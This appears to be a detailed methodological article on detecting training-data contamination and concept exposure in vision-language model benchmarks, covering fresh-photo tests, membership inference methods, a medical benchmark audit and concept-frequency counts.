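Anthropic also tested the models on photos from after their training cutoff and reports a similar distribution of results. This is good evidence that contamination wasn't the main reason for the scores, but without the figures for the newer photos, it's hard to say how large an effect of contamination could have gone unnoticed. The top division of GeoGuessr players can't serve as a reference for comparing published and new photos, because their median error of 151 km was measured on Street View scenes.

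Anthropic also checked for recall in a related test, in which models located people from their tweets. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users from the public dataset and asked where they lived. No model did better than always guessing New York City.

Testing a model on photos that were never online gives a useful minimum for what it can do. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, 2026) used private photos from Europe and Mexico. Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place or city for 66% of them and the country for 93%. The paper reports 100 photos, but nearly all its percentages fit a sample of 41, which would make the margin of error on the 66% about 15 points either way. The result still shows that a model can locate many photos it has never trained on. It doesn't show whether the same model's scores on public photos are inflated,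 because the study had no matched set of public photos for comparison.

### Was o3 trained for the task?

Fresh photos can't detect task training, because a model trained to locate photos gets better at locating new ones as well.

In a comment republished by Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientist Daniel Kang argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on geolocation. Locations, like species names, are easy for a grader to check. Kang's claim is plausible, but it rests on what OpenAI had reason to do, not on evidence that it did so.

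A forum user tried to find such evidence by sending o3 landscape photos with only the words "This picture was taken". In three of five trials, o3 tried to work out the location. But that phrase usually comes before a place or a date. Someone else got the same result with the same words, though o3 made no location guesses in five trials with "Here is a picture". GPT-4o mini, which was less likely to have had such training, behaved similarly. The original poster later suggested that o3 might just have been writing a caption. In any case, a readiness to guess locations is weak evidence of where the skill came from.

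Alexander's counter-evidence is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had less of this kind of training, did almost as well as the reasoning models on the DeepGuessr test. The gap may depend on the measure. On *GeoGuessBench*, GPT-4.1 earned 90% as many points as o3, but its average error was nearly five times as large. James Hays, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, says VLMs are surprisingly good at geolocation even without training for it.

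Performance may have dropped after o3 because OpenAI trained o3 for geolocation more than its successors. Another change, such as in how the models process images, could also explain the drop. Training for geolocation is still a reasonable guess about o3, but the public evidence for it is weak.

### Testing neighbouring tasks

A better way to detect task training is to test similar tasks that no developer would bother to target. The best example so far is a drawing test by the programmer Simon Willison, who asks each new language model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. People often ask him whether developers now train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replies that developers who did so would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles.

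Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, did this systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, and seven models drew each one three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together.

Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of 48. That alone doesn't rule out training, since pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw. Castillo used a regression to adjust for the difficulty of each combination and look for models that did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together. Only one of the 21 estimates was significantly above zero, with Gemini 3.5 Flash scoring 0.27 points higher than expected on bicycles. About one of the 21 should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

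The regression compares each model with the average of all seven, so it would miss training that every developer did equally. Castillo's simple rankings are weak evidence against heavy training by everyone, which should have lifted pelicans on bicycles from near the bottom, but they can't rule out a small boost. The test also measures drawing, and a model can be good at recognising pelicans and bad at drawing them.

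The same design can work for recognition. The rows could be kinds of organism and the columns kinds of picture. A developer might target birds in field photos, since popular tests use them, but probably not mosses or museum specimens. Suppose a model outscores an older one by these margins:

| | Field photos | Museum specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20 points | 6 points |
| Mosses | 5 points | 4 points |

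The 4-point margin for mosses in museum specimens measures the newer model's general improvement. Birds add 2 points and field photos add 1, so the expected margin for birds in field photos is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points. The actual margin is 20, which leaves 13 points unexplained. With 200 pictures in each cell, and the two models disagreeing on about a quarter of them, 13 points would be about two standard errors.

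If the field photos are new, memorised test photos can't explain the excess. The excess would suggest task training, or at least that the newer model had trained on many more bird photos. For geolocation, the rows could be street scenes and indoor rooms, and the columns could be the questions "where was this photo taken?" and "in what year was it taken?" A developer might then target the cell that pairs street scenes with the "where" question.

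### New pictures of new things

Fresh images can also show things that are new. A model may fail to recognise a camera in a fresh photo because the camera went on sale last month. Its score on fresh images would then be low because it hadn't encountered the concept in training, even if it had memorised nothing in the published set.

LiveVQA, a test built from recent news, videos and scientific papers, shows how large this problem can be. Fu, Peng and colleagues collected its images from April 2024 to May 2025 for *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025). Without search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 27% of the basic recognition questions about news images, 22% of those about videos and 0.4% of those about papers. Its average across the three rose from 16.5% to 33.4% with a tool that could search with images.

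Low scores were partly built into this test, because Fu and colleagues removed questions that at least two of four strong models could answer. A difference between these scores and those on an older test therefore shouldn't be attributed to contamination. Some of the images also weren't new for every model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's training cutoff was January 2025, nine months after the collection period began.

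The scores for different kinds of news question suggest that new subjects were part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 identified 51% of the organisations and 39% of the locations, but only 15% of the events. Most organisations and places existed before the model's training, while many of the events didn't. Logos and signs may have helped with the organisations, so this isn't a clean comparison. (GPT-4.1 also named only 6% of the people, against 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because OpenAI discourages its models from identifying people.)

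*Worldwide LiveVQA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version that covers August to December 2025 in ten languages. Models without search did little better than random guessing on it. After the researchers trained models on the new material, the models could recall more of it, but less reliably when the questions were reworded or the pictures were rotated or flipped. This is another reason to doubt that models would always do well on photos from their training data, since a model may have learned an answer and still fail to give it when the question is asked differently.

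Training on new material can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on LiveVQA, its score on the general test MMStar fell from 65.8% to 58.2%. So a newer model can do worse than an older one on a published test even if neither memorised any of it.

The best fresh images are therefore new photos of old subjects. The fairy pitta is ideal, because a photo taken tomorrow will show the same species as one from 2015. A new photo of an old camera would work too. Places are also suitable because they change slowly, but a new building would be a poor choice.

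If some of the subjects have to be new, the choice of reference matters more. Birdwatchers would probably have heard of a newly described species that is missing from the model's training data. The model would then trail them by more on the fresh photos than on the published ones, which would look like contamination. An older model wouldn't know the new species either, so it would be the better reference, provided it also predates the published photos.

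## Testing open-weight models for traces of the test

Fresh photos show how well a model does on images it can't have memorised, but not whether it trained on a particular older photo. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, a tester can look for traces of that photo in the model's probabilities. A VLM that answers in text computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training on an example raises the probabilities of its tokens, so unusually high probabilities may be a sign that the model trained on it.

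Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. As *Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the tester computes a score *s*(*x*) for an example *x* and concludes that the model trained on it if *s*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold *λ*. Researchers judge a scoring method on examples known to be in the training data ("members") and examples known not to be ("non-members"). The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

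### Scoring the least likely tokens

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score called Min-K%, which is the average log-probability of the least likely K% of tokens in a text, with K usually set to 20. A text the model has never trained on tends to contain a few tokens with very low probability, which pull this average down. But a rare word can have a low probability even in a text the model did train on.

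Min-K%++ corrects for this by comparing each token with its alternatives:

token score = (log *p* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The term *μ* is the average log-probability of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those log-probabilities under the same weighting. The Min-K%++ score of a text is the average of the lowest K% of its token scores.

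Suppose a caption begins with "Fairy" and the model gives "pitta" a 20% probability of being the next word. If eight other words have 10% each, "pitta" is the most likely next word and scores +2. If "penguin" has the remaining 80%, "pitta" scores −2. Min-K% would treat the two cases alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that training tends to make each token in a training text more likely than its alternatives, so the +2 is better evidence that the model was trained on the caption.

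Species names are a poor fit for this method. With K at 20, a ten-token caption is scored on two tokens, and a name with two or three tokens is scored on one. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes the normalisation as a remedy for Min-K%'s erratic results on short texts, but normalisation doesn't add tokens. Also, if a tester shows the model the fairy pitta photo and scores the words "fairy pitta", any model that recognises the species will score well. The rest of the original caption, such as the place and the month, is better material because the model can't infer these details from the bird's appearance.

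### Testing whether the model prefers the published order

A benchmark is usually a file with its items in a certain order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to find it likelier than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They join the items into one long text, have the model compute its probability, and repeat this with the items shuffled. The p-value is

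*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If none of 99 shuffles is at least as likely as the published order, *p* is 0.01, and if four are, *p* is 0.05. This is called an exchangeability test because statisticians call data "exchangeable" when its order is arbitrary. Unlike Min-K%++, the test doesn't need examples of known members and non-members to set a threshold.

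With the basic method, very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles, and the model has to process the whole benchmark for each shuffle. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 items. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for one of their benchmarks, which would have taken about 50 billion shuffles with the basic method.

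To see how much exposure detection requires, the researchers trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including ten benchmarks of 500 to 1,533 items. Three benchmarks appeared once in the training data, and the other seven appeared 10 to 100 times. The block method detected all seven repeated benchmarks but none of the three that appeared once, for which *p* ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

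Tests of existing language models on eight public benchmarks found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on science questions, which is borderline after correcting for the number of tests.

The published order of a benchmark often follows a pattern. If a bird test lists its photos by family, "hooded pitta" will often follow "fairy pitta", and a model trained on other text about birds will assign that order a higher probability than a random one, even if it never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark builders to shuffle their items before publication and to state that they have done so. To check benchmarks already published, they ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers, and found no significant preference for the published order of any benchmark they tried.

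The method's larger limitation for a niche test is that it only detects training on the benchmark file. A crawler that picked up the fairy pitta photo from iNaturalist would have found it on its own page, without the photos that surround it in the test. So the method can't detect exposure to labelled images, which is the most likely kind of contamination in an obscure naming test.

### Why the early results for images misled

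*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* introduced the first benchmark for membership inference on large VLMs and a new score, MaxRényi-K%, based on the model's confidence in its output. Scores of this kind sometimes reached an AUC above 90%. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these high AUCs were mainly due to the benchmark itself.

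Its members included photos from COCO, which researchers collected from Flickr before 2014, while the non-members were Flickr photos from after 2024. Cameras, fashions and favourite subjects changed in that decade, so the two groups looked different. In another part of the benchmark, the members were web images and the non-members were images that DALL-E generated from the same captions.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 300 of the Flickr photos to tell the two groups apart. Its AUC was 99.1%, even though it had no access to any VLM and so couldn't detect what one had memorised. They then rearranged the benchmark so that the two groups looked different but every image had been in the training data or, in another version, none had. MaxRényi-K% still separated the groups.

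The table shows its results for LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM, when the model described each image. The last row uses COCO photos from the official training and test sets, which come from the same source.

| Groups compared | MaxRényi-K% | Image classifier without a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Old members, new non-members | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| Two groups of members | 90.9% | 97.3% |
| Two groups of non-members | 79.9% | 99.6% |
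| Members and non-members from the same source | 56.8% | 49.0% |

The 56.8% was the best result on the matched COCO photos across seven scoring methods and four VLMs. No method got above 59% on matched images from six datasets used in later training stages. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did little better, with most AUCs below 65%.

Text benchmarks have had the same weakness. According to *Gap-K%* (2026), the popular WikiMIA benchmark sorts Wikipedia texts into members and non-members by date, while the harder MIMIR benchmark keeps the two groups as similar as possible. Min-K%++ beat Min-K% by 6 to 10 points on WikiMIA, but that is weak evidence of how well it would do on matched groups.

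#### Matching models and the size of the training data

*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) found the same problem in earlier studies of models that match images with captions. Those studies had taken members from LAION-400M and non-members from other datasets. A simple classifier that used only the words in the captions could separate the two groups with an AUC of 98.4%.

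Gomez then trained a CLIP model on 400 million image-caption pairs and held back a random sample from the same collection to serve as non-members. On 27,000 members and 27,000 non-members, the published attacks had AUCs between 50.1% and 51.3%. His own method, which uses the size of the model's error and how much further training on the pair would change the model, reached 53.5%. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it correctly identified 1.75% of members.

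The main cause is the amount of training data. A simple attack on CLIP measures the similarity between the model's embeddings of an image and its caption, which training pushes up. Gomez proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the average advantage of a training pair over an unseen one is at most proportional to *T*/*N*, where *T* is the number of passes over the data and *N* is the number of pairs. If the similarities follow a bell curve,

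AUC = Φ(Δ / (√2 *σ*)),

where Δ is that average advantage, *σ* is the spread of the similarities and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

He trained three models for 32 passes each, and the attack's AUC fell as the data grew:

| Training pairs | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 million | 94.1% |
| 40 million | 62.5% |
| 400 million | 51.1% |

The formula fits the last step well. An AUC of 62.5% means that Δ / (√2 *σ*) is 0.32, and a tenth of that gives an AUC of 51.3%. The formula fits the first step less well, since ten times 0.32 would give an AUC of nearly 100% at 4 million pairs.

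By the same reasoning, ten copies of a photo in a dataset of 400 million should leave about as strong a trace as one copy in a dataset of 40 million. So a fairy pitta photo would be hard to tell from an unseen one even if ten websites had copied it with its caption.

#### Where membership inference works better

Zhu and colleagues identified three situations in which detection is more likely to succeed. One is repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset, where the better methods reached AUCs of 61% to 65% after ten passes. Another is having the exact text that accompanied the image in training, which raised AUCs to between 75% and 79% after only three passes. A tester can copy the caption from the fairy pitta's iNaturalist page, but developers often replace web captions with longer ones written by a model, and outsiders rarely have those.

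The third is to test many images together. Averaging the scores of a set cancels much of the variation between photos. If the AUC for single photos is 55% and the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC for sets of 100 is about 90%. A set the model never trained on would still have about a 10% chance of scoring higher than one it had trained on.

The experiment probably makes pooling look better than it is. All 1,000 sets of each kind came from the same small groups of member and non-member photos, and pooling magnifies an accidental difference between those groups just as it magnifies a real one. With 300 photos in each group, a single-photo AUC of 52.4% would be only one standard error above chance, but sets of 100 drawn from those groups would have an AUC of about 73%.

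### Recovering objects that the caption doesn't mention

A caption rarely lists everything in a photo. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, used this to measure what CLIP models retain about individual training images. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train two models, A and B, on separate random samples of image-caption pairs from the same source.
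2. Take a caption from A's training data and have each model find the closest images in a public collection that neither model trained on.
3. Use an object detector to list the objects in those images, and count how many kinds also appear in the caption's original photo.
4. Subtract B's result from A's.

Model B shows how much one could infer from the caption and general patterns. Anything A recovers beyond that is "déjà vu memorisation". *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) stresses that without B, one could not tell memorisation from ordinary correlations, such as strawberries often appearing near blueberries.

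The paper's showcase example is a photo captioned "Healthy Fruits Have Vitamin D" that contains 44 kinds of object. The images A found contained 39 of these kinds, and the images B found contained 10.

The average effect was much smaller. With 1 million training pairs, A recovered roughly 7 percentage points more of the objects than B. The advantage fell to 3.4 points with 10 million pairs and 1.2 points with 50 million. The models memorised a small share of the pairs much more strongly than the rest. They trained for 200 passes, far more than most VLMs. After 20 passes over the 10 million pairs, the advantage was 2.1 points.

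*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticises the method for counting only objects, since a model may also memorise a layout or a visual pattern. It also notes that a suitable public collection may not exist. For someone with a bird test, the bigger obstacle is that the method requires a second model of the same design, trained on comparable data that excludes the test photos. Jayaraman and colleagues say this requirement prevents the method from being applied to ready-made models.

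Evidence that a model memorised a photo also wouldn't necessarily explain a correct answer in a naming test. Model A might have trained on the fairy pitta photo with the caption "Morning walk, Taiwan", and now respond to that caption by finding pictures of small birds on mossy perches. It would have memorised something about the photo without learning the bird's name.

### An audit of medical benchmarks

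Xu and colleagues combined several of these methods in an audit of medical VLMs. Their audit is the most useful example for a niche test because the subject is specialised and they ran controls that overturned some of their own findings.

The tests covered four open-weight models. Three are general VLMs (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision), and the fourth, CheXagent, specialises in chest X-rays. Only some of the tests included a fifth model, the medical MedGemma. The main benchmarks were the English version of SLAKE (1,061 questions about medical scans), PathVQA (6,719 about pathology images) and VQA-RAD (451 about radiology images). Another 4,999 questions came from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a larger collection.

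The controls were two older general models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, with no documented training on medical questions. This makes exposure to the benchmarks unlikely but doesn't rule it out. BLIP-2 came out in 2023, before OmniMedVQA but after the other three benchmarks.

#### Similar images

For the image search described earlier, the researchers set the cut-off so that only 1% of the figures in the medical collection had another figure at least that close. One encoder flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images and the stricter one flagged 4.2%. These percentages correspond to 19 and 4 images, so SLAKE evidently has only about 96 test images.

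VQA-RAD, a benchmark in the same field, which the researchers treat as clean, had rates of 4.9% and 0.9%. SLAKE's rates were four to five times as high. Neither encoder flagged any of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 ordinary photos, but this shows only that the search can distinguish medical images from very different kinds of images.

Together, the encoders flagged 20 different SLAKE images. The matches showed other patients in all but one case, which was unclear. Two of the published figures were each the closest match for two different test images, which also suggests that the scans look alike rather than that they were copied.

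Xu and colleagues also checked whether the similar images made questions easier. They compared the probability per token that each model gave to the correct answer on the 247 questions about flagged images and on the other 814. The probability was about 31% higher on the flagged questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 3% higher for LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, but 13% lower for InternVL3 and 20% lower for CheXagent. The researchers conclude that any benefit was too small to detect. The mixed results support this, but the paper gives no margins of error, and Qwen2.5-VL's difference is much larger than BLIP-2's.

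#### The order of the questions

The exchangeability tests covered 27 combinations of model and benchmark. With that many tests, a few low p-values should turn up by chance, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Benchmark | Model | *p* | *p* × 27 | *p* for BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.31 |
| PathVQA | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.0020 | 0.054 | 0.0016 |
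| OmniMedVQA | InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, CheXagent | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| OmniMedVQA | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.0008 | 0.022 | 1.000 |
| OmniMedVQA | MedGemma | 0.0028 | 0.076 | 1.000 |

Xu and colleagues dropped the PathVQA finding because the control model BLIP-2 showed the same preference for the published order. PathVQA seems to group questions by their source slide, which could explain the preference even if the models had never seen the dataset. Xu and colleagues kept the finding for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, where neither control model showed the effect, and the findings for all five models on OmniMedVQA. MedGemma's result remains significant under a more lenient correction but not under Bonferroni's.

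Even the findings they kept are open to doubt. BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 on OmniMedVQA means that practically every shuffle scored at least as well as the published order. If the order were arbitrary, a p-value that rounds to 1.000 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. CheXagent and InstructBLIP also got 1.000 on PathVQA. The published order apparently affects the results in both directions, which the method assumes can't happen without exposure.

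The audit's shuffling method is also puzzling. According to the paper, a new round of 10,000 shuffles needs only the saved score for each question and takes about a minute on one processor. In Oren and colleagues' method, the model has to process every shuffled text again, because the probability of an item depends on the items before it. Saved scores add up to the same total in any order, so the audit must have measured something else, perhaps whether easy questions cluster together in the file. A model could show that pattern without having trained on the benchmark.

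The researchers also sorted the questions by a code computed from each one's identifier, and the effects disappeared. They acknowledge that this would happen whether the cause was memorisation or grouping. The effect on PathVQA, which they had already attributed to grouping, disappeared too.

The evidence that Qwen2.5-VL trained on SLAKE's text is therefore suggestive at best. Exposure to OmniMedVQA would be unsurprising, since the only portion in the public copy is labelled as training data. Xu and colleagues advise against using that copy as an unseen test, which is sensible however one interprets the p-values.

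#### Two methods that failed

The audit's other two methods used Min-K%++. One compared a model's score for each question with the median score of the other models. The audit counted it as a sign of contamination if the model's score was more than 100 above the median on over 5% of the questions. On SLAKE, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision each exceeded the median by that much on about 24% of the questions.

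The last method used the 25 questions with the highest scores for each model. On SLAKE, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had the same 25. Two random selections of 25 from the 1,061 questions would share about 0.6 questions on average (25² / 1,061). In an earlier draft, the researchers took this overlap as evidence that the two models had trained on the same leaked material.

Xu and colleagues then added BLIP-2. It exceeded the median by over 100 on 19.8% of SLAKE's questions, against 19.2% for CheXagent and 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision in the enlarged group. Its top 25 questions were also the same as theirs. Even on VQA-RAD, which appeared uncontaminated in the other checks, BLIP-2 shared 21 of its top 25 questions with CheXagent. They withdrew the claim.

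This happened because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had very low scores throughout SLAKE. If these two models score −400 on a yes-or-no question and the others score 0, CheXagent is compared with scores of 0, −400 and −400. Their median is −400, so CheXagent appears to be 400 points better than expected. Adding BLIP-2 with a score of 0 moves the median to −200 and halves the gap to 200, which is still above the cut-off of 100. BLIP-2 then has the same gap. The same thing happened in the real data, where the largest gap fell from about 3,400 to about 1,700.

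Such extreme scores probably come from the formula. In the "fairy penguin" example, "pitta" scored −2 because the model gave it a probability of 20% and gave another word a fairly high probability. With a probability of one in ten million, "pitta" would have scored about −3,200. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 may have given a higher probability to a different wording or format, such as "Yes" where the benchmark has "yes". All the flagged questions had short, fixed answers like this. For CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, about 62% of the questions with such answers exceeded the cut-off, and none of the open-ended ones did.

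To confirm the explanation, the researchers simulated a group of uncontaminated models, two of which had unusually low scores. The method flagged each of the other models on 30.7% of the questions.

### Using these methods on a niche test

Suppose someone has 50 photos of rare birds from iNaturalist and wants to check an open-weight VLM for traces of them. The audit's main lesson is to include at least one model that can't have trained on the photos, ideally one from before they went online. If that model gives the same result, exposure to the photos doesn't explain it. For photos from 2015, there may be no suitable VLM, in which case the tester will have to compare the photos with ones the model hasn't seen.

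Those photos should match the originals in species, photographer, camera and season as far as possible. Zhu and colleagues' image classifier can help check the match. If a classifier with no access to the VLM can tell the test photos from the comparison photos, a membership score could too, so a high AUC wouldn't be evidence that the VLM was trained on the test photos. Because 50 photos are few for training a classifier, it also helps to look through both groups for obvious differences, such as watermarks or image size.

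Someone still needs to inspect any matches from an image search by hand, ideally someone who can tell individual birds apart, or at least the perches they are on. A few dozen matches take about an hour.

Running more tests makes a false positive more likely. Five models and four methods give 20 tests, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64% even without contamination. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.0025. An exchangeability test then needs at least 399 shuffles, because with fewer the p-value can't get that low.

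Even with these precautions, 50 photos are unlikely to show whether a model was trained on the test. With 50 test photos and 50 matched ones, the standard error of the AUC is about 6 points, so a result has to reach about 62% to be two standard errors above chance. Gomez's best attack scored 53.5% on a model trained on 400 million pairs. A result like that would need about 540 photos of each kind to be two standard errors above chance. With 50, a contaminated model and a clean one would usually both score close to 50%.

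## Measuring how common the subject is in training data

A model may score well on obscure subjects because it trained on many other pictures of them, even if none of the test photos leaked. Researchers estimate this concept exposure by counting how often a subject appears in a training dataset, a measure called concept frequency.

### Why human obscurity is a poor guide

People's sense of what is obscure often doesn't match what is rare in the data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 subjects from existing tests appeared in large training datasets and picked out 290 of the rarest. These included the black rosy finch and the Beechcraft 1900 aircraft, but also the ladle, the letter opener and eggnog. Almost anyone can recognise a ladle, but someone who posts a photo of soup usually writes about the soup, so the word "ladle"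 seldom appears in the caption.

A subject that few people know can still have many labeled images online if it attracts enthusiasts. Most people have never heard of Bayle the Dread, a video-game character in one of the sample questions in Kimi Team's *Introducing WorldVQA*, but players post plenty of screenshots with character names attached. Birdwatchers and plane spotters label their pictures even more carefully. Obscurity also depends on language. Another sample question shows a crystal cup from China's Warring States period, which is probably much better documented in Chinese than in English.

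So when a model recognizes a subject that hardly anyone would know, that is only weak evidence that it saw the test, unless the subject is also rare in the training data.

### Counting captions

The usual method is to count captions that mention the subject. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. Ask a language model for other names for the subject, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger".
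2. Find every caption that contains any of the names.
3. Have a second language model compare each caption with a definition of the subject and discard the irrelevant ones, such as captions about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods.

The method needs only the dataset's text, which for LAION-400M is about 60 gigabytes, compared with 10 terabytes with the images. The researchers adjusted the definitions until, in a small hand-checked sample, more than 85% of the captions the filter kept were relevant.

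Suppose that 120 captions contain the English name "fairy pitta", 60 contain the scientific name *Pitta nympha*, and 20 contain both, so 160 captions contain at least one of the names. If someone reads 50 of these and finds that 45 are about the bird, the estimate is 160 × 0.9 = 144 captions about the bird. Searching for "pitta" alone would be a mistake because most of the results might be about bread.

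Udandarao and colleagues split names into single words and count captions that contain all of them, in any order, so a caption about a swallow on a river bank would count as a mention of a bank swallow. To correct for this, they also run the image-tagging model RAM++ and count only the pairs in which both the picture and the caption match. They chose a strict setting for the tagger, which reduces false matches but misses some real ones.

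#### Where the estimate fails

Counting the captions that mention a subject misses pictures whose captions don't name it. A photo of a fairy pitta captioned "Morning walk, Taiwan" would be missed, and Parashar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. Udandarao and colleagues found no subject shared by the picture and its caption in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in a dataset from Flickr.

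Some counts are implausibly low. The same researchers list a count of zero in LAION-400M for the red-necked grebe, which lives across much of Europe and North America. Either the text search or the tagger probably missed it. Names with several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bear", can make counts too high.

Caption counts also miss what a language model learns about a subject from plain text, such as a field guide's description. If a developer has replaced the original captions with longer ones, the names in the training data may also differ from those on the web.

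When a model's training data is secret, researchers can estimate how common a subject is in it by counting that subject in a public dataset. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often subjects appear in four public datasets of very different sizes, and the correlations between the datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Parashar and colleagues found that CLIP, whose training data is private, also did worse on subjects that are rare in LAION. Datasets probably agree less on very rare subjects, because a single website can make up most of the count.

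### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models and found an approximately log-linear relation:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of matching pairs in the training data and *b* is the gain in percentage points each time *n* grows tenfold. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models. The first model was trained on a dataset of 3 million pairs, and the other two on LAION-400M.

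| Matching pairs | 3 million pairs | LAION-400M, smaller model | LAION-400M, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 13.9% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 20.2% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

From the second row to the last, the first model gains about 10 points per tenfold increase and the other two gain about 6, so each equal gain needs ten times as much additional data as the one before. At the first model's rate, raising accuracy on a subject from 20% to 30% might take 900 more pictures (from 100 to 1,000), and going from 30% to 40% would then take another 9,000.

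In the top row of the table, the larger LAION model averaged 60% on subjects with a count of zero, slightly better than on those with one to ten pairs. Many of the zero-count subjects must have been in the data without being counted. A score of 60% on a subject that a search can't find is therefore ordinary for this model and isn't by itself a reason to suspect contamination. The expected score also varies between models, so a line fitted to one model shouldn't be used to judge another.

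#### Could similar images explain the relation?

Common subjects have more training pictures, so they are more likely to have some that closely resemble the test pictures. These close matches might explain the apparent effect of frequency on accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues tested this using the retraining method described earlier. They removed 50 million images similar to the test pictures from a 200-million-image version of LAION, then trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy was substantially lower, but still higher for more common subjects.

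This control is incomplete. According to the paper's appendix, images were ranked for removal by their similarity to ImageNet's test images, but accuracy was measured on 17 classification tests. Close matches to the photos in a bird test, for example, could have stayed in the training data.

A second control addresses that objection better. The researchers examined models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with generated captions and no real photographs, and the relation still held.

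### "Let It Wag!": a test of 290 rare subjects

Udandarao and colleagues turned their 290 rare subjects into a test called "Let It Wag!", with about 130,000 images from Flickr and two search engines. The median subject had about 98 matching pairs in LAION-400M. All 40 matching models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, smaller model | 60.2% | 32.9% |
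| LAION-400M, larger model | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, larger model | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Best model tested (DFN) | 83.4% | 71.9% |

Rarity probably explains only part of the drop. Many of the 290 subjects are birds, snakes and aircraft with close lookalikes, such as the Airbus A300 and A310, and these would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of training pictures.

The test also shows how well a model can do on rare subjects without contamination. The researchers kept only images dated after January 2023, and LAION-400M dates from 2021. They acknowledge that some older photos may have been included because they were reposted, but most of the test images can't have been in LAION-400M. The larger LAION model still picked the right name out of 290 for nearly half of the test images, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. A model can evidently learn a good deal about a subject from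 about a hundred other pictures of it.

### Rare names for familiar things

Parashar and colleagues compared the rarest fifth of subjects in each of nine tests with the rest. A model trained on LAION-400M averaged 52.5% accuracy on the rare subjects and 65.7% on the others. With LAION-2B, which is about five times as large, the figures were 58.4% and 68.6%, so more data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Accuracy was far lower on some subjects, such as the night snake. CLIP scored below 10% on it, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM at the time, also failed to recognise it.

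Part of the problem was the category names. ImageNet has a category called "cash machine", but captions in LAION use "ATM" ten times as often. When the researchers replaced each name with its most common synonym, without changing the model, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, and accuracy on a flower test rose from 68.0% to 76.6%.

A niche test can make a well-known subject look obscure if the test accepts only one of its names. A model that learned a bird as "sand martin" will score low on a test that accepts only "bank swallow", for a reason unrelated to vision. Both the caption search and the list of accepted answers need to include synonyms.

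### Changing the frequency on purpose

The 2024 studies mostly observed datasets as they were. More recent studies changed how often rare subjects appear in training and measured the result, which is better evidence that frequency itself matters.

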